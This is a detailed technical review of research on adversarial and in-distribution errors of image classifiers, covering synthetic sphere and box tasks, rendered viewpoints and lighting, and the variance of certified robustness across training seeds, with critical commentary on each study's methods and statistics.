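In another experiment, training started from a network whose coefficients were all correct. The average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Ordinary training lowers the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points, and errors on points it never samples have almost no effect on that loss.

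### Classifiers that solve the spheres task

The spheres task isn't inherently difficult. A classifier can solve it by checking the input's distance from the origin, and the quadratic network reached a perfect solution when it trained on 50 million fresh points instead of a fixed set of one million.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that needs much less data and doesn't assume that a point's length determines its class. In high dimensions, the distance between two random points is nearly constant for a given pair of spheres. Two points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The method links every pair of points less than about 1.49 apart, which joins the inner points into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. It then computes features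 from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links, and these features separate the cluster from the isolated points.

Garg and colleagues prove that if the dimension is high enough, the features of nearly all points stay the same under any perturbation of up to one eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375 here. In 500 dimensions, a point on the inner sphere is linked to about 99% of the inner training points, and a point on the outer sphere is linked to about 0.0025% of them. Even if a perturbation of 0.0375 changed every distance in the least favourable direction, these percentages would still be about 88% and 0.1%.

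The guarantee covers perturbations in every direction, including those that leave the sphere. But its radius is only about a fifth of the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured along the sphere, so it doesn't show that the spectral classifier is more robust than their network to perturbations along the sphere. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the same data because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

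Nagarajan and Kolter found a different failure on concentric spheres. Their network generalised well but misclassified every training point after they moved it straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere. The move changes the true class, but the network kept the old label. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) trace this to the output bias, a constant added to the network's final score. If a standard network has no biases, doubling the input's length doubles the score, so the score has the same sign on both spheres. A large enough output bias removed the failure completely, as did more training data. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure came from data in which only length distinguishes the classes, and that it doesn't carry over directly to other datasets.

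### Two boxes and a search without gradients

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) uses an even easier task. Each coordinate is a random number, between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so comparing any single coordinate with 15 is enough to classify every sample correctly. The team trained five-layer networks on this task and attacked those with held-out accuracy above 99%, except in two cases where there was too little training data to reach that level.

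They designed their own search because gradient-based searches had trouble in low dimensions. (They put the limit for PGD on the spheres at about 60 dimensions, though Gilmer and colleagues reported failures up to 90.) CMA-Search needs only the network's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Take a correctly classified point as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from this distribution and classify each of them.
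3. If the network mislabels a candidate, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the network's confidence in the correct class, lowest first. Move the centre towards the best ones, stretch the distribution along the directions that worked, and go back to step 2.

The updates in step 4 come from CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an established optimisation method. On the boxes, the search stops if it has found no error after 1,500 rounds. Madan and colleagues say they count only errors inside the training distribution. Their attack rate is the share of 1,000 correctly classified starting points from which the search finds such an error, averaged over ten repetitions.

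In 20, 100 and 500 dimensions, the attack rate was close to 1.0 until the training set became very large. Robustness required almost 100 times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million points weren't enough.

In 100 dimensions, the team added 20,000 errors found by the search to 100,000 ordinary training points and trained again, but the attack rate remained 1.0. They consider this unsurprising, since the errors come from the training distribution and only make the training set a little larger. The experiment is weak evidence about adversarial training as defined by Mądry and colleagues, who search for new failures of the current network throughout training, because the added batch contained only failures of the old network.

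Networks became robust only with large training sets, and even then not every time. To find out why the results varied, Madan and colleagues picked a robust network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions and varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What they varied | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The random choices in CMA-Search | 0.14 |
| The random choices in the optimiser during training | 0.22 |
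| The training sample | 0.08 |
| The network's initial weights | 0.99 |

Only new initial weights brought the high attack rate back. This shows that the same data and training procedure can produce highly accurate networks with very different attack rates. The comparison starts from a single network chosen for its robustness, so it can't show how often initial weights lead to a robust network.

### How far away the failures are

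An attack rate measures local robustness only if the search stays close to its starting point. The published listing of CMA-Search has no radius limit. In 100 dimensions, even the first batch of candidates is typically at a distance of about 10 from the start, because each coordinate changes by about 1. The search's centre can then drift for up to 1,500 rounds.

A simple linear classifier shows how misleading this could be. In 100 dimensions, give 80 coordinates a weight of +1 and the other 20 a weight of −1, and assign a point to the second class if its weighted sum exceeds 900. For random points in the first box, the sum averages zero with a standard deviation of about 58. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded terms, puts the probability of exceeding 900 below

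exp(−2 · 900² / (100 · 20²)) = exp(−40.5) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸,

and the exact probability is far smaller. By symmetry, errors in the second box are just as rare. But at the corner of the first box where the 80 coordinates are 10 and the other 20 are −10, the sum is 1,000, so the classifier gets that corner wrong.

These errors are in the data distribution, but they aren't local in any useful sense. The weight vector has length 10, so the error region is at least 900/10 = 90 from the centre of the box. A typical random point is about 100 from the nearest error inside the box, which is farther than the distance of about 82 between two random points in the box. A search that follows falling confidence without a radius limit could still reach the corner from every starting point, which would give an attack rate of 1.0.

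Giving only 16 coordinates a negative weight and raising the threshold to 1,020 eliminates the classifier's errors in both boxes, so the attack rate must be zero. Nothing changes near typical points, because the only errors removed were in remote corners.

Madan and colleagues give the average distances to the errors they found only in a graph. They write that the distance grows with the size of the training set until the errors lie outside the boxes, and then the attack rate falls. The same happens in the linear example when the last errors leave the corners. The distances would have to be small compared with 82 in 100 dimensions to support a claim about local robustness, and they do not make this comparison in the text.

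Some of the networks may still have had errors fairly close by. Each coordinate of the box is a smooth function of a normal variable, and this function stretches distances by a factor of at most about 8. The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions then implies that if a classifier errs on 1% of the box, at least half of the box lies within 8 × 2.33 ≈ 19 of an error. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit is about 38. An accuracy "above 99%" is compatible with both of these error rates and with the linear classifier's much lower one.

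The table also suggests that the attack rate measures something other than distance. Repeated searches on the robust network succeeded from 14% of starting points on average, so at least one box still contained errors. Without a radius limit, a search starting anywhere in that box is allowed to reach those errors, so a low rate partly reflects how often the search finds them.

The underlying optimisation method, CMA-ES, can also search for nearby errors. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) uses it to minimise the size of image perturbations.

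### Does the boundary explanation fit?

Madan and colleagues consider two explanations for the errors in the boxes. The network's learned function might have narrow spikes scattered across the input range, which stronger regularization (a preference for simpler functions during training) could smooth away. Or the network might misplace the transition between the classes because few training samples fall near it. They favour the second explanation, which they call the ground-truth boundary theory. According to this theory, most points in high dimensions lie close to a true class boundary, so misplacing it even slightly creates errors near most points.

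Their main evidence comes from church-window plots, which map a two-dimensional slice through the input space. One axis runs from a correctly classified point to the error that CMA-Search found from it, and the other is a random perpendicular direction. They colored a grid of points in the slice white if the classifier was correct, red if the point was an in-distribution error, and black if it was outside the distribution. In every plot, a white area was followed by a single connected red strip and then by black, with no scattered red specks.

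This is decent evidence against spikes along the paths the search takes. However, the slices pass through errors that the search found by following falling confidence, which favours large connected regions. A random second axis is unlikely to hit small isolated errors elsewhere. The sphere experiment showed how much the choice of slice matters. The linear classifier would produce the same picture, with correct labels up to the threshold and errors from there to the end of the box.

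The gap between the boxes is a bigger problem for the boundary theory. In 100 dimensions, the closest points of the two boxes are 100 apart. A typical point in the first box is about 208 from the nearest point of the second, about two and a half times its distance from another random point in its own box. A classifier that compares the sum of the coordinates with 1,500 is correct for every point within a distance of 50 from any sample. So it is not true here that most points lie close to where the true class changes.

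Typical points lie close to the edge of their own box, because with 100 coordinates at least one is usually within about 0.1 of its limit. But the space just beyond that edge, shown in black in the plots, is empty and doesn't belong to the other class. A better explanation of the red strips is that training samples almost never reach the corners, so training doesn't correct the network's behaviour there. This agrees with Madan and colleagues that rare regions cause the errors, but it doesn't require the classes to be close together.

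The abstract of the journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), no longer mentions the boundary theory. It presents the findings, including those from searches over rendered images, as evidence against blaming such errors on biased datasets.

### Curves that cross themselves

People can't judge by eye whether a perturbation to sphere or box data is noticeable, or whether a mistake is obvious. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) designed a task that allows these judgements. Each input is a 60 × 60 picture of a curve, and the classifier has to determine whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analyse most, called SineNet, 1,200 random numbers determine the curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve, uses them to check whether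 it crosses itself, and draws the picture.

A ResNet-34, a standard image network, classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly after training on 66 million pictures without repeating any. Test accuracy was 97.95% with about 2 million training pictures and 89.35% with about 33,000.

Kindermans and Staats then ran PGD in two ways. When the search could change any pixel, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. When the search could change only the 1,200 numbers that determine the picture, every result was a genuine curve picture from the data manifold. They recalculated the true class after each change, as the error-region definition requires. The most damaging of nine search radii left accuracy at 94.8%, so keeping the search on the manifold removed more than 90% of the attack's effect.

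The remaining errors were mostly hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each picture was from the true boundary by searching for the smallest change to the 1,200 numbers that would add or remove a crossing. About 6% of ordinary pictures were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the pictures the network got wrong without any attack. Errors found by searching on the manifold were also closer to the boundary than ordinary pictures, though not as close as the errors made without an attack. Errors found by changing pixels were no closer to it than ordinary pictures, and many were obvious mistakes.

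This network supports part of the boundary theory better than the boxes do. A small change can turn a near miss into a crossing, so the two classes touch, and errors on the manifold cluster where the classes meet. But under the theory, most samples should also be near the boundary, and few were. For most pictures, the search found no error on the manifold.

The 94.8% figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. Measured accuracy rose again at larger radii, which is a clear sign that the search missed some errors. Kindermans and Staats explain that large changes often made the curves easier to classify, so PGD was overshooting harder images closer to the starting point. The radii of the two searches also aren't directly comparable, because one measures changes to pixels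 and the other measures changes to the numbers that generate the curve. Even so, the difference between 12.86% and 94.8% is too large to dismiss, and it matches Fawzi and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile when the search could go beyond images the generator can produce.

Kindermans and Staats also added random noise to every training picture so that the training distribution would include the kind of picture that the pixel search produces. The noise had an average length of about 4.8, far more than the 0.15 used in the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay close to the true boundary. PGD still did much more damage than random noise of the same length, so covering a region with random training samples doesn't make a network equally reliable at every point in it.

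At a resolution of 120 × 120, the network became more accurate and more robust on the manifold, with an accuracy of 99.59% without an attack and 98.62% under the best on-manifold search. Without noise training, it became more vulnerable to pixel changes. With noise training, its accuracy was 96.50% at an attack length of 0.15, the length used at the smaller resolution. But with four times as many pixels, an attack must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount, and at 0.30 accuracy was 88.52%, lower than at the smaller resolution. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to require ever more data as resolution grows, because the volume of the region around the manifold increases exponentially.

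## Experiments on rendered images and changed viewpoints

Like the curve program, a renderer generates synthetic data. Given a 3D model, a camera and some lights, it computes the image that the camera would record. The experimenter chooses the distribution, here a range of camera positions and lighting, and can check that a misclassified image belongs to it. Moving the camera doesn't change what the object is, so the correct label stays the same.

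### Photographs show objects in few poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested networks trained on photographs with renders of 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects. Each object belonged to a different class in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception-v3, a standard image network, has 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 83.23% on renders of the 30 objects standing upright at ordinary distances, so it could recognize rendered objects. When the objects had random rotations and positions, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

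Random poses are a harsh test because most of them never occur on a road, and many put the object so far from the camera that it fills little of the frame. Most of the poses the network classified correctly were close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues treat the unusual poses as outside the training distribution and consider labelling an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring local robustness. For each object they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for pitch, 9 for roll and 10 for yaw. A sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in apparent size could also cause one. Depending on the axis, between 69% and 83% of the random rotations caused errors. If those errors had been scattered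 evenly around the circle, the nearest one would usually have been within about 2 degrees of the start. The correct poses therefore seem to cluster in small ranges, several degrees wide, with errors on either side.

Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations. The training images may omit some poses because photographers favour others, or the networks may not withstand small changes even to poses that the training images contain. Tests on a network trained on photographs can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody can list the poses in those photographs.

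They also retrained AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet plus misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. Each class had only one 3D model, so the network could do well on the 30 objects by learning, for example, how one particular fire engine looks from every side. It apparently learned little about fire engines in general.

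### A training set that covers every viewpoint

Madan and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by training networks on rendered images with no preferred viewpoint. They took 40 models in each of 11 categories from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and rendered each model 1,000 times, for 440,000 images in total. Every object had the same plain material and the same background, so a network could not use texture or scenery to guess the category.

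The camera has ten parameters: three each for its position, the point it looks at and its upward direction, and one for the width of its field of view. Each light has eleven: three each for its position, target and colour, and two for its size. A scene has one to four lights, so it has between 21 and 54 parameters in all. The camera's distance from the object was uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 8 units, in any direction, and the camera could be upside down. Test images came from exactly the same distribution. A second test set used ten new models per category.

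The team then ran CMA-Search, their gradient-free search, starting from correctly classified images. Each search varied either the camera or the lights and stopped at the first misclassification or after 15 rounds. The changes in the table are averages over the successful searches, as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Network | Accuracy, seen objects | Accuracy, new objects | Camera attack rate | Camera change | Lighting attack rate | Lighting change |
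|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 74% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 72% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 70% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 58% | 59% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

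The first four are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The top two are designed to make the output insensitive to sideways shifts of the image, but they were still vulnerable to camera movements. The last three are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. For every network, the search succeeded more often, and with smaller changes, when it varied the camera than when it varied the lights.

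Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera parameters of ordinary test errors and found no clear pattern, with errors at all camera positions, tilts and fields of view. People, by contrast, have more trouble with upside-down objects and unusual angles. Inception-v3's accuracy in the earlier experiment also depended on pose, with correct answers clustered around a few rotations. One would expect this difference between the experiments if the clustering came from photographers' habits, since those habits did not shape the rendered training set.

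The experiment is good evidence that networks fail even on viewpoints covered by their training data. However, the test accuracy already shows this, since ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of the images drawn at random from its training distribution.

ResNet18 and the transformers did much better on new objects than the retrained AlexNet. ResNet18's accuracy fell by only 5 points on object models that were not in its training set, and the transformers' accuracy did not fall. The tasks differ in many ways, including having 11 classes instead of 1,000, but a likely reason for the better results is having 40 object models per category instead of one.

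### What the search adds to the test accuracy

These networks were not very accurate, unlike the main network in the sphere experiment. For a network with a 25% error rate, ten independent random images would include at least one error 94% of the time, so we should expect a search over many images to find one.

A view close to a correctly classified one is more likely than average to be classified correctly too, but even a small share of nearby errors would be enough to explain the attack rates. When searching over ten parameters, CMA-ES usually tests 10 candidates per round, so 15 rounds would cover up to 150 images. If each image had an independent chance of about 0.8% of being misclassified, random sampling alone would succeed from 71% of starting points. Madan and colleagues don't report how often random views at the same distance are misclassified. Without that baseline, it's impossible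 to tell how much of the attack rate comes from the search and how much from errors being common.

Common errors seem to explain much of the camera attack's success. From the most to the least accurate network, the attack rates are 45%, 53%, 58%, 71%, 86%, 85% and 85%. The correlation between error rate and attack rate across the seven networks is about 0.95. Seven networks are a small sample, and three of them are closely related, but accuracy predicts the attack rate very well in this experiment, so it is a poor example of accuracy failing to predict robustness.

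Multiplying accuracy by the share of starting images for which the search found no error gives a rough upper estimate of robust accuracy under camera changes. This estimate ranges from about 45% for the anti-aliased network to about 9% for the transformers.

Each rate comes from 20 starting images, with ten repeats. If every repeat used fresh images, ResNet18's 71% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the repeats used the same 20 images, the margin is closer to 20 points, and the difference between 71% and the pretrained version's 58% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the best convolutional network and the transformers is unlikely to be due to chance in either case.

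Finding errors after a change of only 1% or 2% means that correctly and incorrectly classified views are finely mixed, like the specks of classifier B in the toy square. If a network's errors on an object filled one large region, such as all views from below, most correctly classified views would be far from any error. The attack rates on the boxes came without a comparison of this kind, so the rendered images are better evidence about local failures.

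But a small change in parameters can sometimes change the image a lot. The camera can be anywhere from −8 to 8 along each axis. If the percentage refers to this 16-unit range, a change of 1.83% moves the camera by about 0.29 units. A sideways step of that length turns the view of the object by about 2 degrees from 8 units away, and by about 34 degrees from the minimum distance of 0.5. Roughly one view in 15 is from closer than 1 unit, where the turn is at least 17 degrees. The example pairs that Madan and colleagues print do look alike, but an average over all successful searches may hide some large visual changes. Measuring how much the images themselves changed would settle this.

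The published step size is also in doubt. A variance of 1 in every parameter would typically move the camera by about 1.6 units in the first round, far more than the reported distances, so the team must have rescaled the parameters or used a smaller first step. They state that constraints kept the search inside the training distribution, but the published procedure doesn't include those constraints.

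Madan and colleagues regard the rendered failures as support for their ground-truth boundary theory, in which most samples lie close to where the true class changes. They acknowledge that they could not repeat their box plots for images, because the transition between two object categories is hard to define in images. The rendered failures fit other explanations equally well. Moving a camera around a chair never turns the chair into a table, so none of these searches crosses a true class boundary in the parameters it varies. High dimension isn't needed to explain the failures either. The camera search had at most ten parameters, and when a quarter of all views are errors, many correct views can have an error nearby even in three dimensions.

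### Views that people find hard

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine widely used vision models, distinguishes two kinds of unstable view. In an accidental view, the angle hides the object's structure, as when a painting is seen edge-on. Nobody could recognise the object from such an image, so misclassifying it is hardly a fault in the classifier. In an out-of-distribution view, the angle is uncommon but the object is visible, so the image contains the information a classifier needs.

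The rendered training images probably include some views with too little information to identify the object. At the object's distance, the width of the scene in the frame is 2r·tan(φ/2), where r is the camera's distance and φ its field of view. With φ between 35 and 100 degrees, this width ranges from 0.3 units in the closest, narrowest view to 19 units in the most distant, widest one. An object that just fills the frame at the first extreme takes up a sixtieth of its width at the second. Madan and colleagues say they chose the ranges to keep objects fully visible and not too small, but this can't be true for every combination of distance and field of view. Such extremes are rare, but coloured lights, shadows and the lack of texture make other views harder too. Madan and colleagues don't report human accuracy on these images, so we don't know how much of the 25% error rate comes from images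 that people would also get wrong.

People do very well when objects are only rotated. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual poses and asked people and networks to choose between two labels. Four of five specialised vision networks labelled every upright object correctly, and the fifth missed one. On the rotated objects, people with unlimited time were 98.9% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the best of the five networks.

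About half of the rotated images were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, which could have biased the comparison against networks. On the other half, people were still nearly perfect, and the best of the five networks reached 82%. When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the networks, but they still made different mistakes from the networks.

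These results make it unlikely that odd angles are generally ambiguous. They don't carry over directly to the ShapeNet images, because Ollikka and colleagues picked objects that look distinct from different sides and gave people only two labels to choose from, which is much easier than choosing from eleven.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

Madan and colleagues also searched for misclassified views near ImageNet photographs. They replaced the renderer with a network that takes one photograph and estimates what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. The network can shift the camera in three directions, but it can't tilt the camera, change the field of view or alter the lighting. They found misclassified views for ResNet18 and for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions. The 2021 paper shows examples but doesn't give an attack rate.

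With ImageNet, it is no longer possible to check that a failure belongs to the data distribution, because the dataset has no list of permitted camera positions and the view generator had not been trained on it. Madan and colleagues left out the blurry images that the generator sometimes produced, and they call the results only approximately in-distribution. A classifier might also be reacting to faint traces of the generator instead of the new angle. A simple way to check this would be to pass photographs through the generator without moving the camera, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

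In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Madan and colleagues repeat the 71% and 42% attack rates for ResNet18 and say that their findings extend to Co3D, a collection of videos that circle everyday objects. Co3D provides real views from many angles, which reduces the dependence on generated images, but the people filming chose the camera paths, so the full range of possible views remains unknown. The abstract also gives the first rate as "over 71% cases", although 71% is the rate for one of seven networks, and the rates ranged from 45% to 86%.

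Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, took more care over the gap between generated and real images. They began with 100 images of each object from different angles and fitted a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density at each point in space and can render the object from new angles. Then they searched for a whole distribution p of camera settings v that would fool a classifier f, by maximising

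E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p).

R(v) is the image rendered with settings v, y is the correct label, and L is the classifier's loss, averaged over settings drawn from p. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more spread out, so a positive λ favours broad regions of failure over single points. Broad regions matter in practice because nobody can place a real camera at an exact angle, and a quirk of one rendered image is unlikely to recur across a whole region.

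Dong and colleagues tested the method on 100 3D models, each from an ImageNet class. They included a random baseline, which the rendered ShapeNet study lacks. The table gives error rates for λ = 0.01, with the camera allowed to both rotate and move.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views used to fit the radiance field | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the search range | 54% | 48% |
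| Random views from the distribution found by the search | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of that distribution, rendered by the radiance field | 98% | 92% |
| Same camera settings, rendered from the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

For ResNet-50, allowing any view in the search range raised the error rate from 19% to 54%, and searching raised it to 91% on images from the original 3D model. Almost half of the total increase therefore came from the wider range of views, and reporting only the 91% would have made the search look about twice as effective as it was. The drop from 98% to 91% between the last two rows is the part of the error rate that depended on the radiance field's imperfections.

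The failures cover sizeable ranges of viewpoints. With λ = 0.01, the distribution found for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees in yaw, and the network misclassified 89% of the views sampled from it. The pixel perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found were different, because random noise of the same size did almost no harm. Someone walking around one of these objects could come across a failing view by chance.

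ViewFool doesn't measure local robustness, because its search can turn the camera all the way around the object and doesn't start from a correctly classified view or limit the distance from one. Many of the views it finds may be rare in ImageNet, and Dong and colleagues describe the resulting benchmark as out-of-distribution. They restricted the camera's range to keep the objects recognisable to people.

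The researchers also photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and then filmed each object from around the predicted angle. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for each of seven objects, including two toy-sized warplanes, a pineapple and a shoe. It misclassified none of the frames showing an orange, which looks much the same from every angle. Eight objects are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results show that the failures don't depend on rendering.

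The benchmark, ImageNet-V, consists of 10,000 rendered images from the views that fooled ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on it. Most had 70% to 80% accuracy on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best result on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes did not do well, so robustness within a pixel radius apparently gives little protection against a change of viewpoint. Some of the drop occurs because the benchmark contains only views chosen to fool one network, but other designs also fail on these views, which suggests that they share some of the same weaknesses.

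A later paper, *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), trains the classifier on such views and repeats the search for them as the classifier changes. Covering all poses of many kinds of object is harder. According to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), rendering enough images to match the best networks' training sets would require a very large library of high-quality 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

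### Lighting

Evidence on lighting is thinner than evidence on viewpoint. Alcorn and colleagues compared bright, medium and dark scenes and found that each object's accuracy typically varied by at most 2.29 percentage points. This is weak support for their conclusion that lighting doesn't change the overall result, because median accuracy was only 3.09%. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, and 2.29 points is a large difference relative to that median. The lighting attack rates of 25% to 65% on the ShapeNet images are more informative, though the baseline missing from the camera results is missing here too.

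Few experiments vary the light in front of a real camera. *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for the effects of capture conditions, describes only a handful of earlier ones. One tested object detectors on five objects with 64 camera configurations and seven light levels. In another, researchers photographed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a television screen under different conditions. This keeps the scene fixed while the capture conditions change, but objects shown on a screen don't cast real shadows.

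### Newer models

Ollikka and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that accept both images and text. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude from 2024 lost much of their accuracy on rotated objects, as the specialised networks had. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost the same as people, so even then not all models were poor at recognising unusual poses. These models are now several generations old, and their scores don't show what current ones can do.

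Tests from 2026 mostly use harder tasks than naming an object. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asks models to judge from images how far a task has progressed. Most models, especially the small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse when comparing images taken from different viewpoints. Prompting the models to reason about progress in steps helped the weaker ones little. With this prompting, strong models such as GPT-5 improved modestly across viewpoints but often got worse when the viewpoint stayed the same.

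Moved cameras are a more serious problem for robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and are usually trained with cameras in a few fixed places. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which changes to the camera cut such models' success rates from over 90% to below 30%. These rates measure whole tasks, in which one early mistake can ruin the rest, so they aren't comparable to an image classifier's error rate.

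In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), the simulated camera moves around the robot from −90 to 90 degrees in 5-degree steps. GR00T N1.7, one of the models tested, succeeded in 28.4% of attempts at camera angles it was not trained on. A method designed for unknown camera positions raised this to 38.4%.

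## Natural-image classifiers with similar accuracy and different robustness

On the rendered images, the less accurate networks were also easier to fool, so those results can't show how much robustness varies at a given accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, compared networks of similar accuracy on MNIST. They trained ten networks with the same four-layer design and changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in a training run. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%. The networks' accuracies averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

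Le and Cao then used the program α,β-CROWN to search for proofs that changing each pixel by up to ε would not alter a network's label for an image. They tested each network on the first 100 test images and allowed five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% across networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

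A repeat of the experiment used pictures of the surface of Mars, shrunk to the size of MNIST digits, in which the networks had to detect frost. Training stopped at 84% accuracy, and the standard deviation of the networks' accuracies was 0.198 points. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the networks' results on the first 50 images and on the other 50.

| Images | Radius ε | Average share with a proof | Standard deviation across networks | Correlation between halves |
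|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

If all ten networks were equally easy to certify, chance differences over 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The MNIST spread is far larger, and the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. On the frost images, the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, which Le and Cao take as a warning that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new data. But the spread at that radius was only 5.9 points, so there were few real differences between networks that could appear in both halves.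 The correlation is also very imprecise because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

The size of the MNIST spread depends on the radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share with a proof drops by about 30 points for every 0.001. A network one standard deviation above the average at 0.007 therefore has about the same share as the average network at 0.006. Measured by radius, the networks typically differ by about 15%, which is much less dramatic than 28.9 points.

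An image without a proof may have a real failure nearby, or the program may have run out of time. Time-outs are probably common here, because 0.007 is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white, whereas Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of about 0.06 per pixel to fool their digit networks on every image. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences in how easily the program can analyse the networks rather than in how robust they are. Running an attack on the same 100 images would help to separate these two causes.

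Le and Cao compare the spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. This is a good reason to distrust results from a single training run. However, the ten networks had ordinary training, and networks trained for certification might vary less. The experiment also covers only one small architecture and tiny grey images. Its main result still agrees with Madan and colleagues' finding on the boxes, where new initial weights turned a robust network into a fragile one.

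### Inputs that a network labels with confidence

Changing the training method can affect robustness much more than changing the seed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies range from 0% to above 70% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at the usual radius of 8/255. The least robust network labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, and the attacks succeed on every one of them.

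Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in what they call a perceptual manifold, the set of all possible inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these inputs look nothing like photographs. To sample the set for the class "cat", they

1. fill an image with uniform random noise;
2. change the pixels in the direction that raises the network's probability for "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1;
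3. repeat step 2 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the result.

They then calculate the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of many such samples along their principal components and combine them into the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. It is about 10 for photographs of one class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for inputs that the least robust network classifies confidently. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's inputs.

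They explain adversarial examples by arguing that a set extending in so many directions passes close to every image. They illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, which corresponds to distances of about 22 and 7. But the usual radius allows perturbations of length at most 1.74, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is too far away to explain adversarial examples.

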